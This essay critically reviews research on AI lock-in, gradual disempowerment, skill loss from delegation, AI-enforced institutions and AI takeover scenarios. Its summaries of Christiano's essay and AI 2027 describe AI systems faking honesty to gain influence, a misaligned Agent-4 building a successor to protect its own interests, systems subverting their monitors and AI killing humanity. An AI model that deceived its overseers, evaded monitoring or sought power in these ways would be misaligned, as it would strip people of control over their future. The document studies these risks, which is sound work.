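Both sides accept that QWERTY has lasted, but they disagree about whether it does much harm, and on that question the critics have the stronger case. The House apportionment formula may be similar, since it has survived for decades partly because a rival formula would change so little. A system can be very hard to replace even if it does little harm, so how long it has lasted is poor evidence of how bad it is.

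Several things could make delegation harder to reverse over time. A supplier may store records in a form that only its own software reads well. The software collects data that improves the next version, while a disbanded team of human assessors gains no more experience. Colleges stop training assessors if no council hires them. The supplier and the managers who built their careers on the system have a strong reason to defend it, while the benefits of removing it are spread thinly over many claimants. These effects are one possible explanation for the ratchet that Dedyaev described in American welfare systems.

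These costs matter even if reversal always remains legal. Suppose returning to human assessors would save a council £1 million a year by reducing wrong decisions and appeals. If rehiring in the first year costs £3 million, the council recovers the money in three years. If rehiring a decade later costs £15 million, a council that wants its money back within five years will keep the software, even though the software is no better than before. These figures are invented, but a council could estimate its own before signing a contract and again every few years.

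### Skill and reliance

Lost skill can become a trap by itself. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person whose skill $\theta$ runs from 0 to 1 and who delegates a share $p$ of their tasks to an AI with skill $\theta_a$:

$$\dot\theta=\theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta)-\Delta p\theta\big],$$

$$\dot p=\kappa p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2-(1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

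The dots mean rates of change. Skill rises with the tasks people do themselves and fades with those they delegate, at a speed set by $\Delta$. Reliance rises whenever the AI performs better than the person, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly. A person who loses skill therefore delegates more, practises less and loses more skill.

Suppose $\theta_a$ is 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 2. If delegation were fixed, someone who delegated 30% of their work would settle at a skill of 0.54, and someone who delegated 40% would settle at 0.43. If both start at a skill of 0.5 and can adjust how much they delegate, the first eventually does everything alone with full skill, and the second delegates everything and loses all skill. The tipping point is a starting delegation of 33%, and a better AI lowers it. With $\theta_a=0.9$, a person who starts at a skill of 0.5 ends up with no skill if they initially delegate more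 than about 5%.

The model explains how a small early difference could become a large one, but its extreme outcomes come from the equations. Huang and Vishnoi describe it as qualitative and didn't fit it to data from real people. The fall to zero skill also assumes that people learn nothing from the AI's work, and the low-skill outcome is less severe if they do. So far, the experiments with experienced doctors show nothing like a collapse.

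The model assumes that anyone can become perfect at a task with enough practice, so it also implies that people who delegate eventually perform worse than they would have without AI. That assumption is unrealistic for tasks at which AI can become much better than any person, but the loss of skill would still weaken oversight. For this reason, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers should give the needs of overseers as much weight as the agents' capabilities.

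*The enrichment paradox* (2026) has a harsher model, in which people who have lost nearly all their skill can't relearn it even if someone removes the AI, because the speed of learning depends on how much skill remains. This seems wrong for individuals, who all started without the skill. It is more plausible for an organisation whose last experienced assessor has retired, although it could hire a teacher from elsewhere if anyone there still did the work.

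### Who controls the record

Decision-makers can also lose real authority while keeping their skills, because someone else decides what they see. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes this in imperial China. Emperors had the formal right to decide everything, but they couldn't read every report from a large country. The officials who selected the reports and drafted the replies gained much of the real authority.

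Niu describes three versions of the problem. Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the court a deer and called it a horse, then had the officials who contradicted him prosecuted. After that, nobody told the emperor the truth. Late Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military papers, and the eunuchs gained power by deciding which papers went first. The first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for himself, but later emperors needed secretaries to attach a slip with a proposed answer to each document. Emperors usually approved the proposed answer because that took only a stroke of red ink, while rejecting it meant working out another answer themselves.

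AI systems can do all of this work. They may agree with users because people rated agreeable answers highly during training. They also choose which documents to retrieve, and they write the draft. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, studying a case then takes the officer more effort, because she would have to find the evidence the system left out as well as read what is in front of her. Niu adds that this might persist if the system also handles complaints smoothly, because fewer failures would become public and her superiors would have less reason to look for them.

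To test part of this, Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, using a United Nations index that scores online public services from 0 to 1. When a country's score rose by 0.1, its chance of having any entry in a public database of AI incidents the following year fell by about 10 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, and a second method gave a clearer result but covered only six of the countries. But better online services didn't predict a lower rate of recorded incidents among the countries and years studied.

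This is weak support for the theory. The database includes failures by private companies, and the index measures the quality of government websites, not whether AI drafts government decisions. Niu also accepts that a safer government and a more secretive one would produce the same pattern. Robodebt, one of the paper's examples, also fits the theory poorly. Australian newspapers were reporting false debts by January 2017, and a Senate committee held an inquiry that year. The government knew about the complaints and continued anyway, so the main problem was its response.

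The central claim is much easier to test inside an office. An agency could take past cases, randomly change which option the software recommends, and ask officers to decide without telling them about the change. If their decisions follow the changed recommendation in 80% of those cases, the software has most of the real authority. The agency could also leave out a document and count how many officers ask for it, or check whether officers who see one draft consider fewer options than those who see three. Niu lists a narrower range of options, evidence that is harder to audit and weaker routes for challenge as signs of the trap, and an agency could measure all three.

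Niu's stronger claim, that outsiders can't distinguish a perfect bureaucracy from one that hides its failures, is probably wrong, because an independent team could reopen a random sample of closed cases and contact the people affected. The claim that complex government makes the trap nearly inevitable is harder to test, because any official who escaped it could count as an exception. Chinese history has such exceptions, such as in 1562, when the Jiajing Emperor dismissed Yan Song, for years his most powerful Grand Secretary, after an official from the censorate, a separate branch of government, accused Yan of corruption.

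Niu recommends something close to that separate source of information. Systems would log the evidence they left out and why, and would present the case against their own draft. People would have to inspect the evidence before approving important decisions, and whoever judged safety would be independent of whoever improved the performance figures. These measures slow work down. Niu expects that companies under competitive pressure won't adopt them voluntarily, as the oversight game would predict.

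### Models that learn from people who learn from models

People who keep the right to set goals, and who see all the evidence, could still lose some independence if the software shapes their beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to people and then learn from those people again. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent, which is narrower than a loss of likely futures for a whole civilisation.

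In their formal model, one AI advises $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate the same number. Everyone keeps collecting independent evidence. The AI gives each person's view a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's view a weight of $\lambda_2$, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as their own. People treat the AI's answer as new evidence, although it partly contains what they told it earlier. The group fails to reach the truth if

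$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

Suppose there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2. If each person has one unit of evidence, the AI collects $100\times0.2=20$ units, and each person takes back $20\times0.2=4$ units, four times what they started with. The next round multiplies the evidence again, and this recycled evidence soon outweighs anything new that people observe. With weights of 0.05, one unit comes back as only a quarter of a unit, so the recycled evidence fades and the group eventually finds the right answer.

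If the AI adds up everyone's evidence, the condition is easy to meet, because with 100 people both weights only have to exceed 0.1. If it averages their views instead, so that $\lambda_1=1/(N-1)$, the condition becomes $\lambda_2>1$, and people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion could break the loop. The result also doesn't show how wrong the group would be, because any answer except the exact truth counts as false.

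The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 AI agents playing people with opinions on contested questions, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another AI, which the agents believed to be an expert, summarised their opinions back to them. On all four topics, the group ended near one extreme. The simulations show that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert, and the agents received no new evidence.

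The evidence from real use is less clear. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, variety also turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

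A newer version may attract different users or tasks, which would change the messages without changing anyone's beliefs. To reduce this problem, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually. Variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure narrowly missed significance ($p=0.07$). The researchers call the evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments. The evidence is a reason to run them, but it doesn't establish that the loop exists, because what people ask a chatbot about is a poor measure of what they believe. It also doesn't show that the fall would be hard to reverse.

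A benefits office could create a smaller loop of the same kind. If its software learns from past decisions, and officers approve nearly every decision it drafts, it will learn from its own proposals as if they were the officers' independent judgments. Each new version will then seem to agree with the officers even more. The office could prevent this by having officers decide a random share of cases without seeing a draft, and training the software only on those cases. This would also keep officers in practice, so the office would still have some people able to assess cases if it ever wanted to stop using the software.

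## Whether an arrangement could be fixed for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought lists under October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. That would be far more durable than a council's dependence on its software, which the council can still end if it is willing to pay enough for human assessors. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to build such a lasting institution, and they allow that almost nobody may want one whose goals its founders couldn't later change.

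### Storing, carrying out and defending a goal

The argument is that, given AGI, people could store a detailed statement of goals without losing any of it, AI systems could pursue those goals faithfully, and the resulting institution could defend itself if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and arm it.

Written records preserve too little of the founders' views to fix an arrangement for millions of years. The people who wrote the Bible, for example, didn't record enough of their views for anyone to know how they would resolve a dilemma created by a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was a digital copy of a person's brain or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders how they would settle difficult cases. The goals it preserved could be almost anything, including a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion,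 or a rule that major decisions need a democratic vote.

Institutions today must pursue their goals through staff who also want status, safety and a life outside work. AGI could do every job instead. That requires aligned AI, which nobody yet knows how to build, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution's founders would need to solve only a fairly simple version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough. A dominant institution could ban competing AI, so it could use slow systems and spend years checking them. The AI's judgment might also need to match the founders' only roughly, since an AI that enforces a ban on nuclear weapons needn't judge every borderline case as they would have.

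An institution that keeps copies of its software all over the Earth, along with the means to rebuild, can lose them only in a worldwide disaster. The paper cites Ord's estimate that the risk of a natural existential catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so the argument depends on AI being much hardier than people, which it probably would be. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

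An institution would also have to prevent rebellion. The paper's most extreme solution is to replace the whole population with loyal AI, and a less extreme one is to assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight Nvidia A100 chips cost $10 an hour, and together they probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. If software could make that hardware as capable as a person, watching one citizen around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten more years might reduce the cost to between $15,000 and $300. The paper suggests that an institution probably would not need to go so far. It would have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and perhaps from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The paper's main uncertainty is cybersecurity, because a hack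 that does little damage in a divided world might cripple a centralised one.

### Why earlier regimes fell

No regime has lasted nearly this long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years when it lost a war, and the Aztec empire fell to the Spanish and their local allies after about a century. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, thinks that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no other countries.

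Leaders also die, and their successors want different things. Caplan considers this by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. However, the paper also mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both can be true, because a ruler who doesn't die of old age can still lose a war or face a coup. A regime with four independent weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year, would last 25 years on average. Removing one weakness would raise that only to 33 years, and removing three would raise it to 100. To last for millions of years, an institution would have to remove practically all of its weaknesses.

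New technology has often changed what people value. Farming brought larger groups together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end once people had invented everything important. One argument is that it could end much sooner, because no invention is likely to let a powerless faction defeat an institution with unlimited loyal AI.

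Finally, regimes fall to rebellions, often because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, as the KGB's Alpha Group did in Moscow in 1991. Aligned automated forces would remove that risk, and rebels would then have to overpower the institution by themselves.

This is a good reply to the claim that history rules out permanent institutions. It is weaker support for the claim that such an institution would work, since no past regime had any of these advantages.

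### What copying can and cannot protect

A computer can store the same piece of data several times and go by the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

With $p=0.01$, this is about 0.03%. For five copies it is about 0.001%, and each further pair of copies makes an error roughly thirty times rarer.

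A commenter on the Forethought paper asked how much extra storage it would take to preserve data for a billion years. Finnveden calculated this for a petabyte (a million gigabytes), using a failure rate for ordinary computer memory. With one copy, any given bit has a 0.4% chance of surviving. With three copies that the computer compares and repairs every day, the petabyte would still accumulate a million or more errors. With five, the entire petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving. He would then keep five such sets in different places in case of earthquakes and accidents, for a total of 25 petabytes. Storing all of a civilisation's data this way would be a heavy burden, but storing the minds of a few decision-makers would be easy. The calculation assumes that somebody keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware throughout.

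Independence matters even more. If one in ten of the 1% errors strikes every copy at once, three copies are wrong about 0.12% of the time, five copies about 0.10%, and a thousand copies still about 0.10%. Extra copies protect against cosmic rays and dropped hard drives, but not against a mistake that every copy makes for the same reason. Such mistakes are likely when the copies are identical minds.

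Stored text is easier to preserve than a mind because it never has to change. Any difference between two copies is an error, and a computer can repair it without understanding the text. An AI that enforces the text has to keep learning about a changing world, so its copies will differ for good reasons as well as bad ones. Error correction can ensure that a computer performs every step of the learning correctly, but correct learning might still alter the AI's goals. The concepts behind a goal can also shift. The instruction to pay the right amount of Housing Benefit to the right person could survive as text for a million years, but if people could copy themselves, someone would have to decide who "the right person" was.

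Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to limit this drift. The institution could regularly restore its AI systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly. Before an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and compare their conclusions. If an AI had to spend years researching a subject, copies that had spent less time on it could supervise the work and approve each new design. If a particular argument kept changing the systems' goals, the institution could prevent them from considering it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress.

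One commenter described a case that these precautions might miss. In a civilisation committed to producing as much happiness as possible, an AI system finds an argument for a more efficient method. The argument is wrong but convincing because of a reasoning flaw that all the systems share, so fresh copies would probably find it convincing too. Finnveden broadly agreed that this is an open question for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. He thought a very conservative institution could give nearly all its AI systems narrow jobs and forbid anything like philosophy, though he added that this seemed like a bad idea.

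The commenter doubted that anyone could stop philosophy while keeping technology, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. The commenter also said that if the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than whether lock-in was feasible. This is a strong reason not to build such an institution, but it might not deter fanatics who don't care about the loss.

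Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their claims about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to total stability but can't rule out every source of change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. Lasting for trillions of years would mean leaving the Earth and possibly meeting aliens. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible, and they think the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. This is the probability that such a society is feasible, which is separate from the probability that anyone will create one.

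### The chance of lock-in over time

There is still a simple reason to take the possibility seriously. If a society has a fixed chance $h$ of entering a permanent state each year, the probability that it has done so after $t$ years is

$$1-(1-h)^t.$$

If lock-in has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the chance that it will have happened is 39% after 100 years and 92% after 500. Over millions of years, it becomes practically certain.

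The conclusion holds only if the yearly chance doesn't fall too fast. If it starts at 0.5% but halves every century, the total chance never passes about 63%. The yearly chance could fall if, for example, countries banned the necessary technology and inspected one another. But a ban that worked for thousands of years would itself be an extremely stable arrangement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that if the stable states that seem plausible today ever became permanently very unlikely, some stabilisation would already have taken place.

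The formula also assumes that a society never escapes lock-in. If a locked-in society had a 0.1% chance of breaking free each year, and could later become locked in again, it would spend about five-sixths of its time locked in, for an average of a thousand years at a time. Such a period would be terrible under a bad regime, but it wouldn't determine the society's long-run future.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argues in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that a society might be much less likely to escape lock-in than to enter it. He notes that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it indefinite. Digital people who think much faster than humans could also fit a great deal of politics into one century. None of this shows which arrangement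 would win, since a 92% chance of some lock-in is compatible with rule by AI, by a dictator or by voters.

### A constitution that AI enforces

MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought describes how such an institution might work. A dominant country, company or coalition writes a constitution, then trains an AGI to understand it and have the goal of enforcing it. The AGI might run the country directly, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases. The founders store copies of the AGI in many places and reload the original to check that the systems now enforcing the constitution haven't drifted as they learned. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon and question the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

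A single country could do this at home without dominating the world. Two countries could also bind each other with a treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that such an agreement could persist even if both sides came to regret it. Both would then be locked into a rule that they wanted to change.

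MacAskill lists several other ways today's values might last. Rulers might stop dying, or they might choose what their successors and subjects want. A dictator who had designed his people to support him would not need to spy on them. People might also edit their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith in a religion or a party. Once all major inventions had been made, new technology would stop upsetting the balance of power. And if star systems prove much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, even without a world government.

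A regime could achieve all this in stages. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 95% chance of success, the regime has a 36% chance of completing twenty stages, which would take more than ten million years. A regime that faced the same 5% risk every decade would have less than a 1% chance of lasting even a thousand years. Lasting millions of years in this way therefore depends on whether rulers can keep doubling the time for which their power is secure, and no government has come close to doing so.

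MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean, so a fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%. The estimate is an average over different ways the century could go, so it is consistent with a century that is certain to settle a third of the variance, but also with a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything and a two-in-three chance that it settles nothing. He doesn't derive the figure from a model, so it is mainly useful as an indication of how seriously he takes these mechanisms.

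### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He objects that immortality is far from enough to give anyone stable values or control of the world. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software can also last forever, but it "consistently rots". Hanson doubts that AGI will store its values in a separate part of itself that learning can't affect. He also thinks that only one of MacAskill's scenarios comes close to putting a single power in charge. In that scenario, one AI rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and Hanson is sceptical that this will happen.

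Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can answer some of these objections. Their institution would compare its AI systems with the originals and reset them, which a city can't do with its citizens. Old software usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, and an institution that controlled its own hardware could prevent that. They agree with Hanson that AGI might not keep its values separate, which is why they propose all the testing and supervision. They also don't need one AI to race ahead, since they assume an agreement among most of the world's powers. It is uncertain whether the powers would ever agree, and Hanson's doubts about a takeover carry more weight on that question than his doubts about storage.

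Hanson adds that any power that came to dominate the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a regime could still last a hundred million years before any aliens arrived.

### Competition between societies

Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in, but he later listed lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. He expects technology to reduce most causes of change, including death, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what its people are doing. But technology seems less likely to end conflict between societies. A foreign rival could still attack a government that has total control at home, or force it to change to keep up.

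He sees several ways in which that competition might stop. Whoever first automates research could gain a lead over everyone else equivalent to several centuries of progress. The great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. But he says he is "far from confident" in his reasoning. Finnveden accepts that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice, but still sees a non-trivial chance that one institution dominates, the powers agree on a compromise, or the balance between them becomes stable.

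Competition might not leave people in control either. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks agriculture arose this way. A world government, strong cooperation among states or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future in principle, and he finds it hard to see what would prevent it without any of them. Karnofsky notes that unrestrained competition might have a predictable result, a galaxy populated by whichever beings work hardest and fight best.

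Nearly the same conditions that would stop this drift would also let somebody fix an arrangement permanently. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates this problem. MacAskill wants humanity to spend centuries reflecting on its values before it does anything irreversible, which would require institutions strong enough to restrain competition. Hanson replies that a central power able to do that could easily fix values itself, and that values would probably converge much faster under such a power than under competition. In his book, MacAskill acknowledges part of the difficulty as a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

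### Fixing an outcome or a way to change it

The same methods could preserve very different divisions of control. Founders could lock in algorithmic rule by giving an AGI a final goal and allowing no further human input. They could make it obey one family or party, and then only the rulers could upset the arrangement, for instance by quarrelling or changing their minds. Or they could make it enforce the results of elections. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change the system by voting.

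An AGI that enforced elections could address one of the main worries in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that a government could safely ignore voters once AI did all the work. The machines would act against a government that refused to leave office, so voters could keep their power even if nobody needed their labour. This would work only if the AGI were reliably aligned with the constitution. If it weren't, citizens would have lost their usual means of resisting.

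If founders fix an outcome, their mistakes last as long as the institution does, whereas a fixed procedure lets later generations correct them. The 1941 apportionment law is a small example, since Congress can still replace its formula. A fixed procedure is clearly the better choice for people unsure of their own values. The three authors think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

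A procedure is harder to protect, however. Someone who can't change the voting rules may be able to change who votes, just as redefining who counts as a resident can shift House seats without changing the apportionment formula. If a party has the support of 4 million out of 10 million voters, and the law lets it create new citizens who share its views, it needs only a little over 2 million of them for a majority. A constitution meant to last for millions of years would therefore have to say who may vote, including whether digital people can, and its drafters would have to decide this before they had encountered any digital people.

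Voters might also use the voting procedure to abolish it. If they hold an election every four years, and each time there is a 0.1% chance that they permanently hand over power, the chance that they have done so is 22% after 1,000 years and 92% after 10,000. If the constitution requires them to confirm the decision at the next election, and the two votes are independent, the chance falls to one in a million per election, or only 22% over a million years. But the votes might be correlated, as the errors of identical AI systems are, because the same propaganda or trusted AI adviser could persuade people both times.

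The constitution could forbid voters to give up their power permanently. Someone would then have to judge which laws do that, and few would do it explicitly. People can also lose power in small steps, with no single vote to strike down. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to lock-in by the founder of Formation Research, says that even a precise definition is extremely hard to put into practice. If the AGI made these judgments, people would keep the right to vote on everything else, but the AGI would have real authority to decide which of their choices were too permanent to allow.

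## Scenarios, forecasts and public opinion

Founders could perhaps make an arrangement last for millions of years, but that matters only if events lead somebody to try. Scenarios describe, step by step, how that might happen. Writing one forces an author to say who does what and why, which can show that a chain of events is coherent but not that it is likely.

Each added detail makes a story less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has an 11% chance. A broad outcome can still be likely even if every detailed story that leads to it is unlikely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known AI scenario, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific case is valuable even if that case is unlikely. Readers tend to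 find a story more probable when it has more detail. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people about a deadly flood somewhere in North America and others about a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake. The second group gave the higher probability, although the flood they were asked about would also count as a flood in North America.

### Targets that replace aims

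In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods and badly for other goals. For example, a police force can reduce the number of reported crimes more easily than it can prevent crime. Machine learning widens this familiar gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.

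In Christiano's scenario, people give AI systems targets that stand in for what they want. At first they notice when a target goes wrong and correct it. As the economy grows more complex, correcting targets becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people automate the correction too, using another measurable target. Companies end up manipulating their customers, and laws only appear to solve problems. Christiano thinks there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind.

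The essay's second part is more violent. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. They would score well, because doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. Giving more power to systems that seem honest would reward the appearance of honesty, whether or not it was real. Such systems would behave well until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack set off more failures than people could recover from. People might also lose control without any visible disaster, for example if a general one day gave an order and nobody carried it out.

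The first part depends on the claim that correcting targets eventually becomes too hard for people. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, agents became accurate once the penalty for wrong answers was high enough, which suggests that correction works when somebody knows what to penalise. DWP could likewise start counting increases in Housing Benefit if it wanted to. Nobody has shown at what point people would no longer be able to make such corrections.

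Christiano also worried that people might not respond until they got a clear warning, and that fixing every small failure might mean no medium-sized warning ever came. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a medium-sized warning, and OpenAI's quick response to it is mildly encouraging.

Christiano told AXRP (2021) that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation, an estimate that accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment definitely failed as badly as possible, he would expect to lose almost everything. His essay is therefore compatible with thinking that things will probably go fairly well, and in it he warns that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

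### A race with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more specific story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person. Agent-4's aims differ from those OpenBrain tried to give it, and the company's safety researchers have some evidence of this but no proof. A Chinese rival is two months behind. After someone leaks a memo about the problem, the government joins OpenBrain's executives on an Oversight Committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

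In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Ministers, generals and members of Congress come to rely on Agent-5's excellent advice. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations", and it has already subverted the systems meant to monitor it. The officials keep their formal authority but have almost no real authority left. In the story, people's last plausible chance to control their future comes in December 2027, amid a booming economy and unusually friendly politics. The story ends with AI killing all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

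In the slowdown ending the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a system whose reasoning people can read. This slows progress at first, because the replacement speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Later systems are aligned and vastly more capable, and they obey a committee of roughly ten to twenty executives and officials. The 2028 election is mostly fair because enough committee members want it to be. After that, the committee either gives up its power to Congress and eventually the public, or keeps it indefinitely. The story presents both as plausible. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox sum up the two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is a little harsher than the text.

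Which of these futures happens depends on whether two people change their votes. This claim about path dependence is contestable. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from MIRI, a research institute that is very worried about AI, calls the race ending the only realistic path and describes the slowdown as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". If that is right, the vote hardly matters, because the slowdown would fail too. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could also argue that the vote hardly matters, because the race would end well. The vote is decisive only if alignment would fail in a rush but succeed with a few more months of work.

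The title is also easy to misread. *AI 2027* now carries a note saying that its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI when they published it, but that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, might still put the chance that AGI arrives later or never at about 80%.

### Governing by crisis

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a less dramatic scenario for the years leading up to 2049. AGI systems choose which events reach officials' attention and favour those that provoke the strongest reaction. Governments therefore spend their money and assign their best analysts to one visible crisis after another. An economist who could have forecast the next crash leaves because emergencies keep interrupting the work. Human judgment starts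 to look slow and expensive, so officials delegate more to the AGI systems and lose even more expertise. Elections and budget votes continue throughout, while the AGI systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them in the 2020s.

The turning point comes when an institution's capacity to question the AGI falls below a level it can afford to rebuild. Sahoo models that capacity, $C$, as

$$C_{t+1}=C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha),$$

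where $D_t$ is the share of decisions delegated in year $t$, $\delta$ is the yearly loss from delegation, and $\alpha$ is a further loss that applies only when people don't use their skills. With $\delta=0.08$ and $\alpha=0.09$, the simulation reaches the point of no return after about 18 years. Giving people formal ways to challenge decisions extends this to about 25 years, and protecting the budgets of long-term institutions extends it to about 38. Only a complete redesign, which also requires human deliberation on major decisions and limits how far money can buy political influence, leads to recovery.

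These dates are not very reliable. An institution that delegated everything and never used its own skills would lose 17% of its capacity a year and have 3.5% left after 18 years. Sahoo also tests other rates, and at the extremes of those ranges the same loss would take from 9 to 65 years. The choice of rates affects the result more than any reform short of the full redesign. The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and the recovery depends on an extra assumption. One source for the rate of skill loss is a psychology paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which, judging by its title, seems to support a different claim.

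The mechanism Sahoo describes is more useful than the numbers. Sahoo proposes tracking how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Governments could record both now, though a fall in challenges could also mean that the recommendations had improved. Sahoo also warns that a public register of complaints could reassure people even while almost no complaints succeed. Publishing the success rate would help guard against this and take little effort. The proposal for protected budgets is less unusual than the others, since governments already shield some long-term institutions, such as central banks, from daily politics.

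### A negotiated slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a story in which people keep control. It is "a recommendation, not a prediction", although its authors think it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at everything) would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China act together and delay it until 2040.

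The turning point is a deal between the two countries that each can verify. In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, calls a joint regulatory regime for AI its linchpin. Companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the world spends the extra decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely, and keeps the process reversible.

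Reversibility has a drawback here, because either government could also reverse the deal. A country that thought it was ahead might be tempted to leave, so the plan needs checks that can detect cheating before the cheater benefits. The plan also leaves open what happens after 2040. If the superintelligence is aligned, people could keep control or knowingly hand over much of it.

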